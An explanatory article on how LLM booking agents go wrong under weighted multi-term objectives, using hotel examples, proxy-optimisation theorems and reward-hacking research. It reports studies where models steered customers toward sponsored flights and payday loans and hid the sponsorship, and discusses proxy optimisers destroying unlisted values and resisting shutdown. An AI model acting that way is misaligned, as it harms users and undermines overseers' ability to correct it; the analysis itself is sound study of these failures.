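# How LLM agents go wrong when a goal has several weighted terms

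## Goals with several terms, and how an agent chooses by them

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts for a user through tools. The model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies to prompts. The tools are software that lets it search a booking site, open a listing, fill in a form or pay. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent booking a hotel goes through this loop several times. It reads the request, runs a search, reads the results, opens a few listings, and then either searches again or books.

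Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set entry requirements for their catalogue of 30 deployed agents instead of choosing a definition. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal over several steps, change something in the world through its tools, and handle under-specified instructions. Hotel requests are usually under-specified. Someone who asks for "a decent place near the station, not too expensive" has not said how much extra a better place is worth. The request may also not come directly from the traveller. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a booking agent may take its instructions from a travel-planning agent that has already reworded what the traveller asked for.

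To book anything, the agent needs a rule for ranking the options. This rule is its objective, and it can be a formula or a sentence. Each component of the objective, such as the price or a penalty for low review scores, is a term. A penalty is an amount that counts against an option when the option falls short of a target, and a weight is a number that sets how much a term counts relative to the others. A hard constraint is a condition that an option must meet whatever its other merits, such as a bed for two or check-in on Friday.

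Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, a study of how well LLMs turn requests in plain words into optimisation problems, give the general form:

minimise f₀(x) + Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x), subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0

Here x is an option and f₀ is its base cost, usually money. Each vᵢ measures how badly the option violates one preference, with zero meaning the preference is satisfied, and wᵢ is the weight on that violation. The hⱼ are the hard constraints.

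### Four hotels and one formula

Take four hotels that all meet the user's hard constraints, for a stay of one night, and an objective with a single penalty:

J = price + λ × max(0, 9 − score)

max(0, 9 − score) is the number of points by which a hotel's review score, out of 10, falls short of 9. A hotel that scores 9 or above has no penalty. The weight is λ (lambda), and the agent should pick the hotel with the lowest J. With λ at 90, the sums are as follows.

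| Hotel | Price | Review score | Shortfall from 9 | Penalty at λ = 90 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | 7.0 | 2.0 | $180 | $300 |
| B | $180 | 8.2 | 0.8 | $72 | $252 |
| C | $240 | 8.5 | 0.5 | $45 | $285 |
| D | $290 | 9.0 | 0 | $0 | $290 |

B wins, with C $33 behind it.

The price is in dollars and the shortfall is in review points, so λ must be in dollars per point for the two to be added. λ is therefore an exchange rate, the amount of one term worth giving up for one unit of another. At λ = 90, each additional point, up to a score of 9, is worth $90. Moving from A to B costs $60 and gains 1.2 points, worth $108, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from B to D costs $110 and gains 0.8 points, worth only $72, so it isn't. When a chooser's decisions imply an exchange rate in money, economists call that rate willingness to pay.

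Each of the four hotels is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other hotel on the menu is at least as good on both price and score and better on at least one of them. A fifth hotel at $200 with a score of 8.0 would not be Pareto-efficient, because B is cheaper and has a higher score, so no positive λ could make the fifth hotel the best choice. Among A, B, C and D, the best choice depends on the weight, and a weight at which it changes is called a switch point.

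### When terms may be added up

Scoring each attribute separately and adding the scores is standard practice in multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Adding the scores assumes, roughly, that how much a person values one attribute does not depend on the level of another.

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) distinguishes two conditions that the rough version combines. Mutual preferential independence requires that the trade-offs among any group of attributes not depend on the levels of the rest. With three or more attributes, an additive formula that ranks every option correctly exists if and only if this condition holds (with two, the theory needs a related condition on trade-offs). Difference independence requires that the value of an improvement in one attribute not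 depend on the levels of the others.

Preferences can meet the condition on trade-offs but fail the one on improvements. Smith and Dyer's example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a quantity that rises with consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a correct additive formula exists. But if an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the person will naturally say 0.6, while the correct additive formula requires about 0.45. A formula built from the natural answers can therefore rank lives in the wrong order, even though the questions were reasonable and the answers honest.

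The same mistake is easy to make with hotels. Suppose the stay is three nights, and someone replaces the nightly price in J with the total but leaves the penalty alone. J is now $540 for A, $612 for B, $765 for C and $870 for D, so A wins even though the user's taste has not changed. A better room is worth more over three nights than over one, so the value of a review point depends on the length of the stay, which a fixed penalty per stay does not reflect. Multiplying the penalty by the number of nights makes B win again.

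J itself has a reading that makes its assumptions easier to inspect. For each hotel, ask what price would make a hotel scoring 9.0 exactly as attractive. For B the answer is $180 plus whatever the user would pay for the missing 0.8 points, which at $90 a point comes to $252. J is therefore the price of an equally good 9-point hotel. Smith and Dyer derive a formula of the same shape for a doctor weighing job offers: salary, plus a dollar amount for the city, plus a dollar amount for prestige. It holds only if the amount for the city does not depend on prestige and neither amount depends on the salary. They call the assumption about salary restrictive, since a doctor might well pay more to live in San Francisco on a higher income. J carries the same restriction, because it prices a point at $90 whether the room costs $120 or $290. (It also charges every point of shortfall alike and gives no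 credit above 9, which is a choice about the form of the penalty.)

### Where an agent's objective comes from

The intended objective is the ranking that the user would endorse on full reflection. The written objective is what the agent receives, which is sometimes a formula. A developer can put J into a program that scores the listings, which makes the arithmetic exact, or into the prompt for the model to apply, which is less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models explicit costs for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision in stylised medical cases. They then inferred the costs that best explained the models' decisions. These implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but many stopped short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way.

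More often the objective is stated in words, and the model has to choose the weights. Goel and colleagues tested this with a published benchmark of hospital rosters that assigns weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 to different violations. They replaced the numbers with the phrases "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious", hid the original weights, and used them only for scoring. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote solver code from the description, it reached the published optimum on 9 of the 15 rosters and missed the others by one or two penalty points. When it had to produce a roster directly, without first formulating the problem, it never reached the optimum, and on 13 of the 15 it broke a hard constraint or returned no roster at all.

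Guessed weights came close on these rosters because the phrases give the terms' order of importance, and the order was nearly enough. But the phrases do not give ratios. "Far more serious" could mean a weight of 30 as easily as 100. The choice on the hotel menu depends on the ratio. "Good reviews matter a lot to me" could reasonably mean $60 a point, which selects B, or $200 a point, which selects D.

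The remaining and least visible source of an exchange rate is training. A model given no exchange rate will still book something, and which way it leans depends on the text it learned from and the responses its developers rewarded. The exchange rate it applies then is its default preference. Nobody writes this number down, so anyone who wants it has to infer it from the model's choices. Asking the model is unreliable, since Yamin and colleagues found that the cost ratios models reported often did not match the ones their decisions implied.

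### Three ways to book the wrong hotel

The written objective may differ from the intended one. Suppose B is a long ride from the user's meeting, the other three hotels are next door to it, and the user would pay $40 to avoid the ride. J has no term for location, so an agent that follows it perfectly books B at $252. Adding $40 for the ride brings B to $292, so the hotel the user wanted is C, at $285.

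An agent can also create this gap itself when it translates a request. Goel and colleagues wrote 75 problems in which the request ranks its wishes in strict order, and cost matters only between options that satisfy those wishes equally well. Their own method got six wrong. In five of those, it had combined the wishes and the cost into one weighted sum, so a large enough saving could outweigh a wish that the request had ranked above cost.

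A different failure occurs when the request doesn't specify the exchange rate between terms and the model supplies its own. Asked to find somewhere "well reviewed but not too expensive", a model that values a review point at $40 by default books A, and one that values it at $200 books D, though both follow the request. Real models do diverge like this. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) offered 28 models a choice between a $148 hotel with a score of 8.0 and a $281 hotel with a score of 8.2, and they did not all choose the same one.

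More searching cannot supply the missing number, because it is a fact about the user. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) illustrates this with a simpler choice, between acting and holding back when an event may or may not occur. If the penalty is 100 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss, acting is the better choice once the probability of the event exceeds 100/(100 + 500), or one in six. If either penalty is missing, there is no threshold to compare the probability with, however good the estimate. The paper therefore includes a prompt that tells the model to state first which penalties are missing, and to compare the options only when both are present. A booking agent in the same position could ask the user for a rate, or at least disclose the one it is using.

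Finally, the agent may have the right objective and not carry it out. Suppose the prompt contains J with λ at 90, and location is not an issue. The agent opens the listings for A, C and D, stops before it reaches B, and books C, which is $33 worse than B. This loss, measured by the intended objective, is called regret. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai et al., 2025) found the same pattern in travel-planning tasks where the simulated user asked outright for the best option, such as the cheapest. The agents met the hard constraints in 70–90% of tasks but came near the best available plan in only 20–60%. *COMPASS* attributes this mainly to agents exploring too few options; faulty tool use was rare in the strongest models.

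These failures can lead to the same booking. Suppose a user who values a review point at $90 finds that the agent has booked D. Someone may have typed 200 for λ, or the prompt may have contained no rate and the model's default was high. The prompt may also have been correct but the agent looked only at A and D, in which case D was the better of the two, at $290 against $300 for A. Reading the prompt shows whether λ is wrong or missing. If the prompt is correct, the next thing to check is the log of listings the agent opened. If B is in that log, the model made an error in applying the formula.

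## Terms missing from the objective, and terms someone else adds

Because J has no term for location, an agent can rank hotels by J with the right λ and correct arithmetic and still book a useless one. For example, hotels A to D might all be next door to the user's meeting, while the search also returns hotel E, which costs $110, scores 8.2 and is seventy kilometres away.

J is 110 + 0.8λ for E and 180 + 0.8λ for B, which has the same score, so E beats B by $70 whatever λ is. E is also cheaper and better reviewed than A. D beats E once 110 + 0.8λ exceeds 290, which happens when λ is above 225. C beats E only when λ is above 433, and by then D is far ahead of both. The agent therefore books E at every λ below 225 and D at every λ above it, and no weight on quality makes it book B.

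A developer who sees the agent book E may conclude that it undervalues quality, and raise λ. The agent will keep booking E until λ passes 225, then switch to D, which costs $110 a night more than B. Adding the missing distance term corrects the choice between B and E directly. If J includes μ dollars for each kilometre between the hotel and the meeting, E's total rises by 70μ and B's doesn't change, so B beats E at any μ above $1, whatever λ is. For a user who values a review point at $90 and would pay $2 to be a kilometre nearer, E's total is 110 + 72 + 140 = $322, against $252 for B, so booking E means a regret of $70.

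E's bad location helps explain its low price. Hotels can charge more for a good location, so an agent that looks for low prices and ignores location will tend to find hotels in bad locations.

### What happens to attributes nobody listed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a general model of this pattern. A person, called the principal, cares about L attributes of the world. A state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and the principal's utility U increases with each number. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a function that also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

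The person gives an AI system (the "robot") a proxy, a utility function covering only J of the L attributes. This J is a count, unrelated to the hotel formula. The robot changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can get. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot behaves.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility, U, is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The resource constraint caps the sum of their squares at 100. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. During this optimization, utility rises at first, then levels off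 and falls.

By Theorem 1, if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, and then use that resource to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would increase, so the state could not have been final.

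As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this does not yet show that the person is worse off, because the missing attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. A smaller example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* helps show why. It has two attributes, x and y, with utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either attribute uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. Neither attribute can go below 0. Utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A robot told to maximise x alone goes to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25.

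If the floor of y drops to −10, the robot pushes y all the way down, because that still frees a little of the resource. x rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total is now −5.68. Lowering the floor further increases the loss on y, but x never passes 4.33.

The general condition is compactness. For any utility level u, the possible states with utility at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough move in any direction either is impossible or takes utility below u. By Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any u, however low, the robot ends up with utility at or below u when the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

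The proof reuses the exchange. Because the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, shifting a little from a missing attribute to one that the proxy counts raises the proxy score, so the new state must have utility below u. The robot eventually reaches proxy scores above the set's maximum, so it also ends up outside the set. A low floor matters because the exchange has to reduce the missing attribute. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an endless path along which utility keeps returning to u or higher, and someone could write an incomplete proxy that rewards following it.

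Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when to expect compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The set is compact if returns diminish, so that sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and if U and C meet some conditions on their form. The robot then keeps increasing attributes it already has plenty of by giving up others that are getting scarce.

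### Whether the harm has to follow

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when a proxy does harm. One objection is that the compactness condition can hold even when the proxy does no harm. If the two-attribute example starts at x = y = 2, the total is 4. Maximising x alone raises the total to 4.25, so the person gains, because y reaches its floor before the robot can do damage.

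The other complaint is that compactness is too strong a condition, since no utility function with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Neth maps the total x + y to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails and Theorem 2 no longer guarantees harm, but the robot still goes to the same bad corner.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this means that the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If it holds, maximising the proxy leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds when the person starts at x = y = 3, because the total there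 is 6 and no state with y at 0 does better than 4.25. It fails when they start at x = y = 2, because the total there is only 4.

Nobody disputes the mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the requirement on floors next to their theorem, but then write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" whichever attributes the proxy contains. That claim goes further than the theorem, and Neth is right to object. Neth also has the stronger argument about utilities with a worst value, at least for travel. A bad hotel booking may lose the user money and make them miss the meeting, but the loss has a limit, so compactness fails and Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

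A weakness of Actual Balance is that it nearly assumes the conclusion. Theorem 1 puts the missing attributes at their floors, Actual Balance adds that the floor is worse than the present state, and the conclusion follows in one step. But a user can check the assumption, because it needs only a ranking of states. For example, they can say whether any saving would make up for the worst possible location.

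Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 requires the proxy to rise with the features it counts, but does not require those features to be valuable in themselves. For example, hotel guests care about the stay, and a review score is useful because good stays usually produce good scores. If some hotels buy reviews, an agent that searches hard for high scores at low prices will find those hotels, and the correlation between scores and the quality of the stay will be weakest among the hotels it picks.

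### Two remedies and what they require

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to let the instructions refer to the full state of the world. The robot may improve the attributes in the proxy, but it must keep every other attribute at its starting value. The proof defines the proxy as the person's own utility with the missing attributes fixed at their starting values. The proxy then equals the utility at every state the robot may visit, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

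Keeping the other attributes fixed is the difficult part. The robot has to recognise and preserve attributes that nobody listed, and intervene to restore them if they change by themselves. A booking agent may have an easier job when the user has travelled before. If the user asks it to match the last booking on everything except price and score, it will reject E, as long as distance is one of the fields it can compare.

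The other remedy is to update the proxy as the work goes on. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either sends a new proxy or switches the robot off. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because the robot could improve the proxy slightly before the first inspection while destroying a great deal of something else. The only safe policy is therefore to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

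Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient. The supplement *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) explains that such a robot may reduce an attribute missing from the proxy to increase one that is included, but does not reduce anything needlessly. The person then puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, so each exchange moves some of the resource from where it adds less utility to where it adds more. Small moves always raise utility, because the gain is proportional to the size of the move, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant is proportional to its square. The person has to reassess the sensitivities before the moves add up to a large one.

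Used together, the remedies reach the best possible state. The proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, a small increase in y takes a quarter of the resources that the same increase in x does, so giving up some x for more y raises the total from 6 towards 6.64. Utility never falls, and it stops rising only when all sensitivities are equal, because until then another exchange would raise it. That state is the best one available, given diminishing returns and the increasing resources needed for each further gain in an attribute.

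Neth objects that computing sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and the person's utility. Someone who could do that would not need a proxy. Neth suggests the less demanding approach of watching whether things are getting better or worse, and stopping when they get worse. This gives up the guarantee of reaching the best state. It also depends on someone noticing the decline in time and on the system not blocking shutdown.

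This approach suits hotel booking well until the agent pays. A user who never thought to mention distance will probably notice "70 km from your meeting" on a confirmation page and refuse. The agent could also ask about location before it searches, but that requires one of them to think of it first. Once the agent has paid a non-refundable rate, it is too late to correct the objective.

### From a fixed menu to a negotiation

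The exchange in these proofs requires a state that is slightly worse on one attribute and slightly better on another, and a list of five hotels may not contain one. If E had not appeared in the search, leaving location out of J would not have hurt the user, because the other four hotels are all next door to the meeting. The loss also cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst hotels on the list. So when an agent picks from a short fixed list, a missing term creates a risk of a bad choice, but the theorems do not show that a bad choice is inevitable.

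The comparison with doing nothing also changes. A user with no room may prefer E to sleeping in the station, and then the agent has helped, though less than it could have. Neth distinguishes ideal proxy loss from actual proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is regret in the sense used for the hotels. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the one the proxy leads to, and it is negative when the outcome is better than the starting state. Using the full objective is worthwhile whenever the added burden is smaller than the ideal loss. For hotel E, the ideal loss is $70, and using the full objective means adding one term to a formula.

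The example comes closer to the theorems when the agent searches more widely. Suppose hotels scoring 8.2 line the road out of town, and their price falls by $1 per kilometre, from $180 at B to $110 at E. If λ is 90 and J has no location term, an agent that follows J always books the farthest of these hotels it can find.

| Search radius | Price of the hotel booked | J as written | J with $2 per km added |
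|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | $180 | $252 | $252 |
| 10 km | $170 | $242 | $262 |
| 30 km | $150 | $222 | $282 |
| 70 km | $110 | $182 | $322 |

The search radius plays the same role as the floor in Theorem 2. Each extra kilometre improves the agent's score and makes the booking a dollar worse for the user. In the travel-planning tests by Qin and colleagues, agents fell short mostly because they explored too few options. Making agents search more is sound advice when the objective is complete, but here a term is missing, so a more thorough agent books a worse hotel.

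An agent that negotiates can create the exchange even if it isn't on a menu. The manager of B might take $15 off for giving up the right to cancel and another $10 for a room above the kitchen. J has a term for neither, so the agent accepts both and the total drops from $252 to $227. A user who would have wanted $50 for those concessions is $25 worse off than with an ordinary room at B. If the manager then offers a discount for the user's phone number and travel history, the agent will take that too. Theorem 1 applies almost literally here, with the hotel supplying the trades. The loss depends on how low the floors are, and they are much lower for an agent with access to a bank account or private data than for one that can only choose a room.

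Listing every attribute does not remove the problem entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an objective for a restaurant that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet scores highest when satisfaction is sacrificed completely. Both terms are present, but the objective trades them off at the wrong rate. The paper shows that such objectives exist but notes that it does not show how likely they are, which would require a probability distribution over the objectives an AI system might end up with.

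### A term for the operator

An objective can also contain a term that the user never asked for. Suppose a booking site earns a commission on D and wants its agent to favour that hotel. At λ = 90, D's total is $290 and B's is $252, so subtracting a bonus of more than $38 from D's total would make the agent choose D over B, and the user would see only the recommendation.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how language models act when the company running them wants sponsored products favoured. They described seven kinds of conflict between company and user, such as whether to recommend a more expensive sponsored product, hide a flaw in it or promote a harmful service. In the main experiment, the model was a flight booking site's assistant, helping a customer who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. It could choose between a sponsored economy flight for $1,200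 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $699. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, included a request to favour the sponsoring airlines. One of its three versions read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", followed by the airlines' names.

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

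The models recommended the sponsored flight to customers with well-paid jobs 64.1% of the time, and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. Income may not fully explain the difference, because the well-paid customers mostly wanted to fly for leisure, such as to visit friends or attend a concert, while the others had urgent problems at home or work.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models the commission rate (1, 10 or 20%) and the customer's wealth (between $400 and $200,000). They then fitted the models' choices with a weighted sum:

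log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the sponsored and ordinary fares, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β its weight on the customer's money and γ its weight on the company's. Most models had a high α and responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent. On a common scale, GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35, and Gemini 3 Pro had 2.57 and 0.01. For many models, the sponsor's term therefore seems to have worked as a flat bonus for being sponsored, largely regardless of how much the company stood to earn. The evidence is limited because the formula explains only a small part of the variation in most models' choices, and a model that nearly always recommends the sponsored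 flight can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises.

In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the air travel writer Gary Leff argues that the finding amounts to "LLMs follow instructions", because the operator told the models to favour sponsors and they did. He adds that the experiment treats the cheapest flight as the best, although a more expensive flight on this route is sometimes better and a wealthier traveller may well pay for a preferred airline. He also says the finding is not evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer their users today.

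He is right on the last point. The experiment shows how models respond to prompts that researchers wrote, not to any company's actual prompt. His point about quality is weaker. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so differences between airlines should roughly cancel out, and the sponsored fare was always at least $500 higher. In another test, the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, and the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, which a preference for better airlines can't explain.

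The models were partly following instructions. Wu and colleagues describe their prompts as suggestions that left the decision to the model, but most readers would take "try to guide customers" as an instruction. However, the same three prompts led models to recommend the sponsored flight at rates from 28% to 83%, so the weight given to the sponsor's interest against the customer's money also depended on the model. Adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests lowered the rate for many models, though often not to zero. It raised the rate for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in almost every condition, often to more than 90%.

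The results of a test with payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive, are harder to explain as obedience. The system prompt asked the model to promote two lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Users described problems such as rent they could not pay. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of its answers, and Claude did so in 0–1%. The instruction required the model to judge whether a loan would help the user, and a model that judged carefully should rarely have recommended one.

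An agent that carries out the operator's objective perfectly still books the wrong flight, such as a more expensive one, if that objective differs from the traveller's. The traveller may also have no way to tell. Wu and colleagues looked at cases where customers had already chosen an ordinary flight and the model brought up a sponsored one anyway. They found no false claims about either flight, but on average the models left out the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the lowest rate in the main experiment, left it out at least 95% of the time.

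Some payments to the operator don't distort the choice. View from the Wing quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that it would probably be acceptable for ChatGPT to take the same cut from whichever hotel the user books. If the cut is a fixed fee per booking, it adds the same amount to every hotel and doesn't change the ranking. A fixed percentage can change the ranking because it pays the operator more for expensive hotels. At λ = 130, B costs $284 by J and D costs $290, so the agent should book B, which is better by $6. A 10% commission pays the operator $18 on B and $29 on D, so an agent that counted the operator's dollars equally with the user's would book D.

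## When a small error in a weight changes the choice

A wrong λ often doesn't change the booking. Among the four hotels next to the user's meeting, B has the lowest J whether λ is $60, $90 or $130 a point, so the agent books B at any of these values. A developer can find where the booking changes by writing each hotel's J as a function of λ.

| Hotel | J | λ = 49 | λ = 51 | λ = 90 | λ = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
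| A | 120 + 2.0λ | $218.00 | $222.00 | $300 | $400 |
| B | 180 + 0.8λ | $219.20 | $220.80 | $252 | $292 |
| C | 240 + 0.5λ | $264.50 | $265.50 | $285 | $310 |
| D | 290 | $290.00 | $290.00 | $290 | $290 |

A and B tie when 120 + 2λ = 180 + 0.8λ, which gives λ = 50. B and D tie when 180 + 0.8λ = 290, which gives λ = 137.5. These are the menu's two switch points. The agent should book A when λ is below 50, B when it is between 50 and 137.5, and D when it is above 137.5.

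Each switch point is also the price of an extra point, which is $50 when moving from A to B and $137.50 when moving from B to D.

No value of λ makes C the best choice, even though C is Pareto-efficient, because it beats B only when λ is above 200 and beats D only when λ is below 100. If a user looks at the list and prefers C, this form of penalty can't express that preference.

### How much the user loses

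Suppose the user's λ is 51 and the developer writes 49. The agent books A when it should have booked B, so the user gets a room that is $60 cheaper and 1.2 points worse. The regret is only $1.20, because at $51 a point A comes to $222.00 and B to $220.80. When the user's λ is close to a switch point, the two hotels are nearly tied, so the user loses little by getting the wrong one.

The same holds for any objective that is a weighted sum. Let w be the intended weights and u the written ones. Let x be the best option by the intended objective and y the option the agent books, which is the best by the written one. Regret is J_w(y) − J_w(x). Because y is the best option under u, J_u(x) − J_u(y) is zero or more, and adding it to the regret cannot make the total smaller:

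regret ≤ [J_w(y) − J_w(x)] + [J_u(x) − J_u(y)] = Σ (wᵢ − uᵢ) × (vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x))

Regret is therefore at most the sum, over all terms, of the size of the error in a term's weight times the difference between the two options on that term. A term with the right weight, such as price here, adds nothing to the sum. For the user at 51, the bound is 2 × 1.2 = $2.40, twice the actual regret.

On a fixed menu the differences between options have a maximum, so the bound on the user's loss shrinks to zero as the weight error does. Even a tiny error can still change the booking a lot, but the loss will be small. In the extreme case of the hotels along the road out of town, each kilometre takes $1 off the price. If the user values being a kilometre closer at $1.01 and the developer writes $0.99, the agent books a hotel 70 km away instead of one in the city centre, and the user loses 70 cents.

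The bound limits the damage from a small error, but when a weight is already far off, a small change that crosses a switch point can cause a large loss. For a user whose λ is 90, a written λ of 51 costs nothing and a written λ of 49 costs $48. At 51 the weight was already $39 too low, but because of the gap between the hotels, the agent still booked the right one. A developer who sees the right booking therefore can't conclude that the weight is nearly right. Running the agent at a series of weights would show how far away the nearest switch point is.

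The bound also helps in judging an agent that applies its weights loosely, as many models did in the tests by Yamin and colleagues. If such a model behaves as though λ were 49 on one run and 51 on the next, its bookings will alternate between A and B. The alternation matters only if the user's own λ is far from 50, even though it looks alarming in a log.

### Errors of units and ranges

A change of scale can cause a large weight error even when nobody has misjudged the user. Suppose λ is 90 for a score out of ten, and the agent moves to a site that scores hotels out of five. The four scores become 3.5, 4.1, 4.25 and 4.5, and the target of 9 becomes 4.5. Every shortfall halves, so the correct λ is now 180. If the developer leaves it at 90, each point on the old scale counts for only $45. J is then $210 for A and $216 for B, so the agent books A. Under the intended objective, J is $300 for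 A and $252 for B, so the regret is $48.

If the developer also forgets to change the target, every total rises by $405 and the ranking stays the same. A site that scores out of 100 causes the opposite error, because an unchanged λ of 90 is then worth $900 per point on the old scale. The agent books D, with a regret of $38.

Decision analysts usually avoid mixed units by rescaling each attribute so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. This creates a subtler version of the problem, because the weight on an attribute must then depend on how widely the options differ on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments on whether people make this adjustment. When people stated directly how important each attribute was, their weights did not change with the range.

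On the menu of four hotels, prices span $170 and scores span 2 points, worth $180 at λ = 90. The correct weights after rescaling are in the ratio 180 to 170, or about 0.51 for the score and 0.49 for the price, and B wins. If A sells out, the remaining prices span $110 and the remaining scores span 0.8 points, worth $72, so the weights should change to 0.40 and 0.60. If the developer keeps the old weights, the agent treats 0.8 points as worth slightly more than $110, and the loss of a hotel the user never wanted makes it book D, which is $38 worse than B.

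### Extreme options

Because the bound multiplies the weight error by the difference between options, an unusual option can increase the regret from the same error. Suppose the list also includes a hostel, F, with rooms at $25 and a score of 5.0. At λ = 90, its J is 25 + 360 = $385, too high for the agent to choose it. But if a change of scale halves λ to 45, F's J falls to $205, below A's $210. The agent then books F, and the regret is $133, compared with $48 without F on the list.

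(A term left out of the objective is one whose written weight is zero, so the error is the whole weight. For hotel E, seventy kilometres away, the bound is 70 × $2 = $140, and the actual regret was $70.)

As with a missing term, a wider search makes a wrong weight more dangerous, because it turns up more options like F.

### Many options with noisy scores

Even when the weights are exactly right, the numbers they multiply can be wrong. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error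 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

Suppose every hotel on a list costs $180 and deserves a score of 8.2, but the displayed scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. At λ = 90, these errors give J a standard deviation of $18. If the errors are normally distributed, the hotel with the lowest J tends to look better as the list gets longer, even though every hotel is equally good.

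| Hotels on the list | Average displayed score of the winner | How much better it looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.37 | $15 |
| 10 | 8.51 | $28 |
| 100 | 8.70 | $45 |
| 1,000 | 8.85 | $58 |

These users are disappointed, but they have no regret in the sense used here, because every hotel was equally good. Regret appears when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose B has thousands of reviews, so its 8.2 is accurate. Some new hotels, also at $180, have a true score of 7.8, but they have few reviews, so the errors in their displayed scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. Each has a 16% chance of showing more than 8.2. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five such hotels and 97% with twenty. When that happens, the agent books a hotel that is 0.4 points worse than B, a regret of $36.

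*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists this kind of error among the ways that optimising an imperfect measure goes wrong. Noise makes the link between the measure and the goal inexact, and the resulting bias grows as the optimisation gets stronger. A similar pattern appears when a language model writes N answers and developers keep the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), quality under this and related methods first improves and then declines, and one study it covers shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of these methods.

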